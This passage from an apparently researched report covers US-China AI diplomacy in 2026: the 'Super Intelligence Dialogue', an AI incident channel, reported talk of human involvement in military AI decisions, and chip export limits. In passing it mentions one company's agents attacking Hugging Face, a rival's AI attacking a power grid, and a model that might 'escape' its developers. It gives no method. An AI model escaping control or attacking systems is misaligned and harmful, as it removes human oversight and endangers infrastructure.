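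The next written result came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. An attack by one company's agents on another company in the same country, like the one on Hugging Face, might or might not count.

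*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described plans for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be the first agenda item to concern how laboratories develop AI, but Bessent did not say the two countries had agreed to it.

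Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, but Xinhua reported a general proposal by Xi, while Bessent described a commitment about armed forces.

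If both leaders did make that commitment, it goes much further than the one from 2024. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a human would slow such decisions, so the rule would restrain both countries' armed forces. It might require less change from Washington, because the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In Bessent's wording, "involved" could describe a human who approves every strike or one who watches a screen while the system fires. Nobody has said which military actions are "major" or how either side would check the other's compliance. Until the two governments publish a text, Beijing or a future American president can deny that any promise was made.

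### What the suspicion has blocked

The chip limits stayed in place throughout. The licensed H200 sales may have made the September agreements easier to reach, but in the CNBC interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Xi had met Trump despite the limits. Chinese suspicion and American controls have not prevented the two governments from talking, setting up a way to warn each other, or stating a common rule about nuclear weapons.

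These results suit governments that distrust each other, because a country doesn't need to believe in its rival's good intentions to want a warning when the rival's AI system is attacking its power grid. Suspicion can still weaken the channel. If Washington warned Beijing that a Chinese model had escaped, Chinese officials might wonder whether the warning was an excuse for new restrictions. They might also hesitate to report an escape themselves, since the Americans could cite it as proof that Chinese laboratories are careless.

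Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. So far it has consisted of promises and messages, which need no chips, and exchanging test methods would need few. The restrictions would matter more for research on controlling advanced systems. If Amodei is right that weak models teach researchers little about dangerous ones, Chinese scientists with fewer chips have fewer chances to study dangerous models, and American scientists have less to learn from their Chinese colleagues. Anthropic also refuses Chinese customers, so a Chinese evaluator could not buy access to Claude to test it. Under Beijing's draft, an American evaluator could still test a restricted Chinese model online, but the developer would have to obtain a licence before the evaluator could run the weights in the United States.

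The talks have not produced any limit on how powerful a model either country may build, or any inspections. Chinese suspicion may have contributed to this, but the United States had not proposed these measures or a joint slowdown, so China had no such proposal to accept. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.
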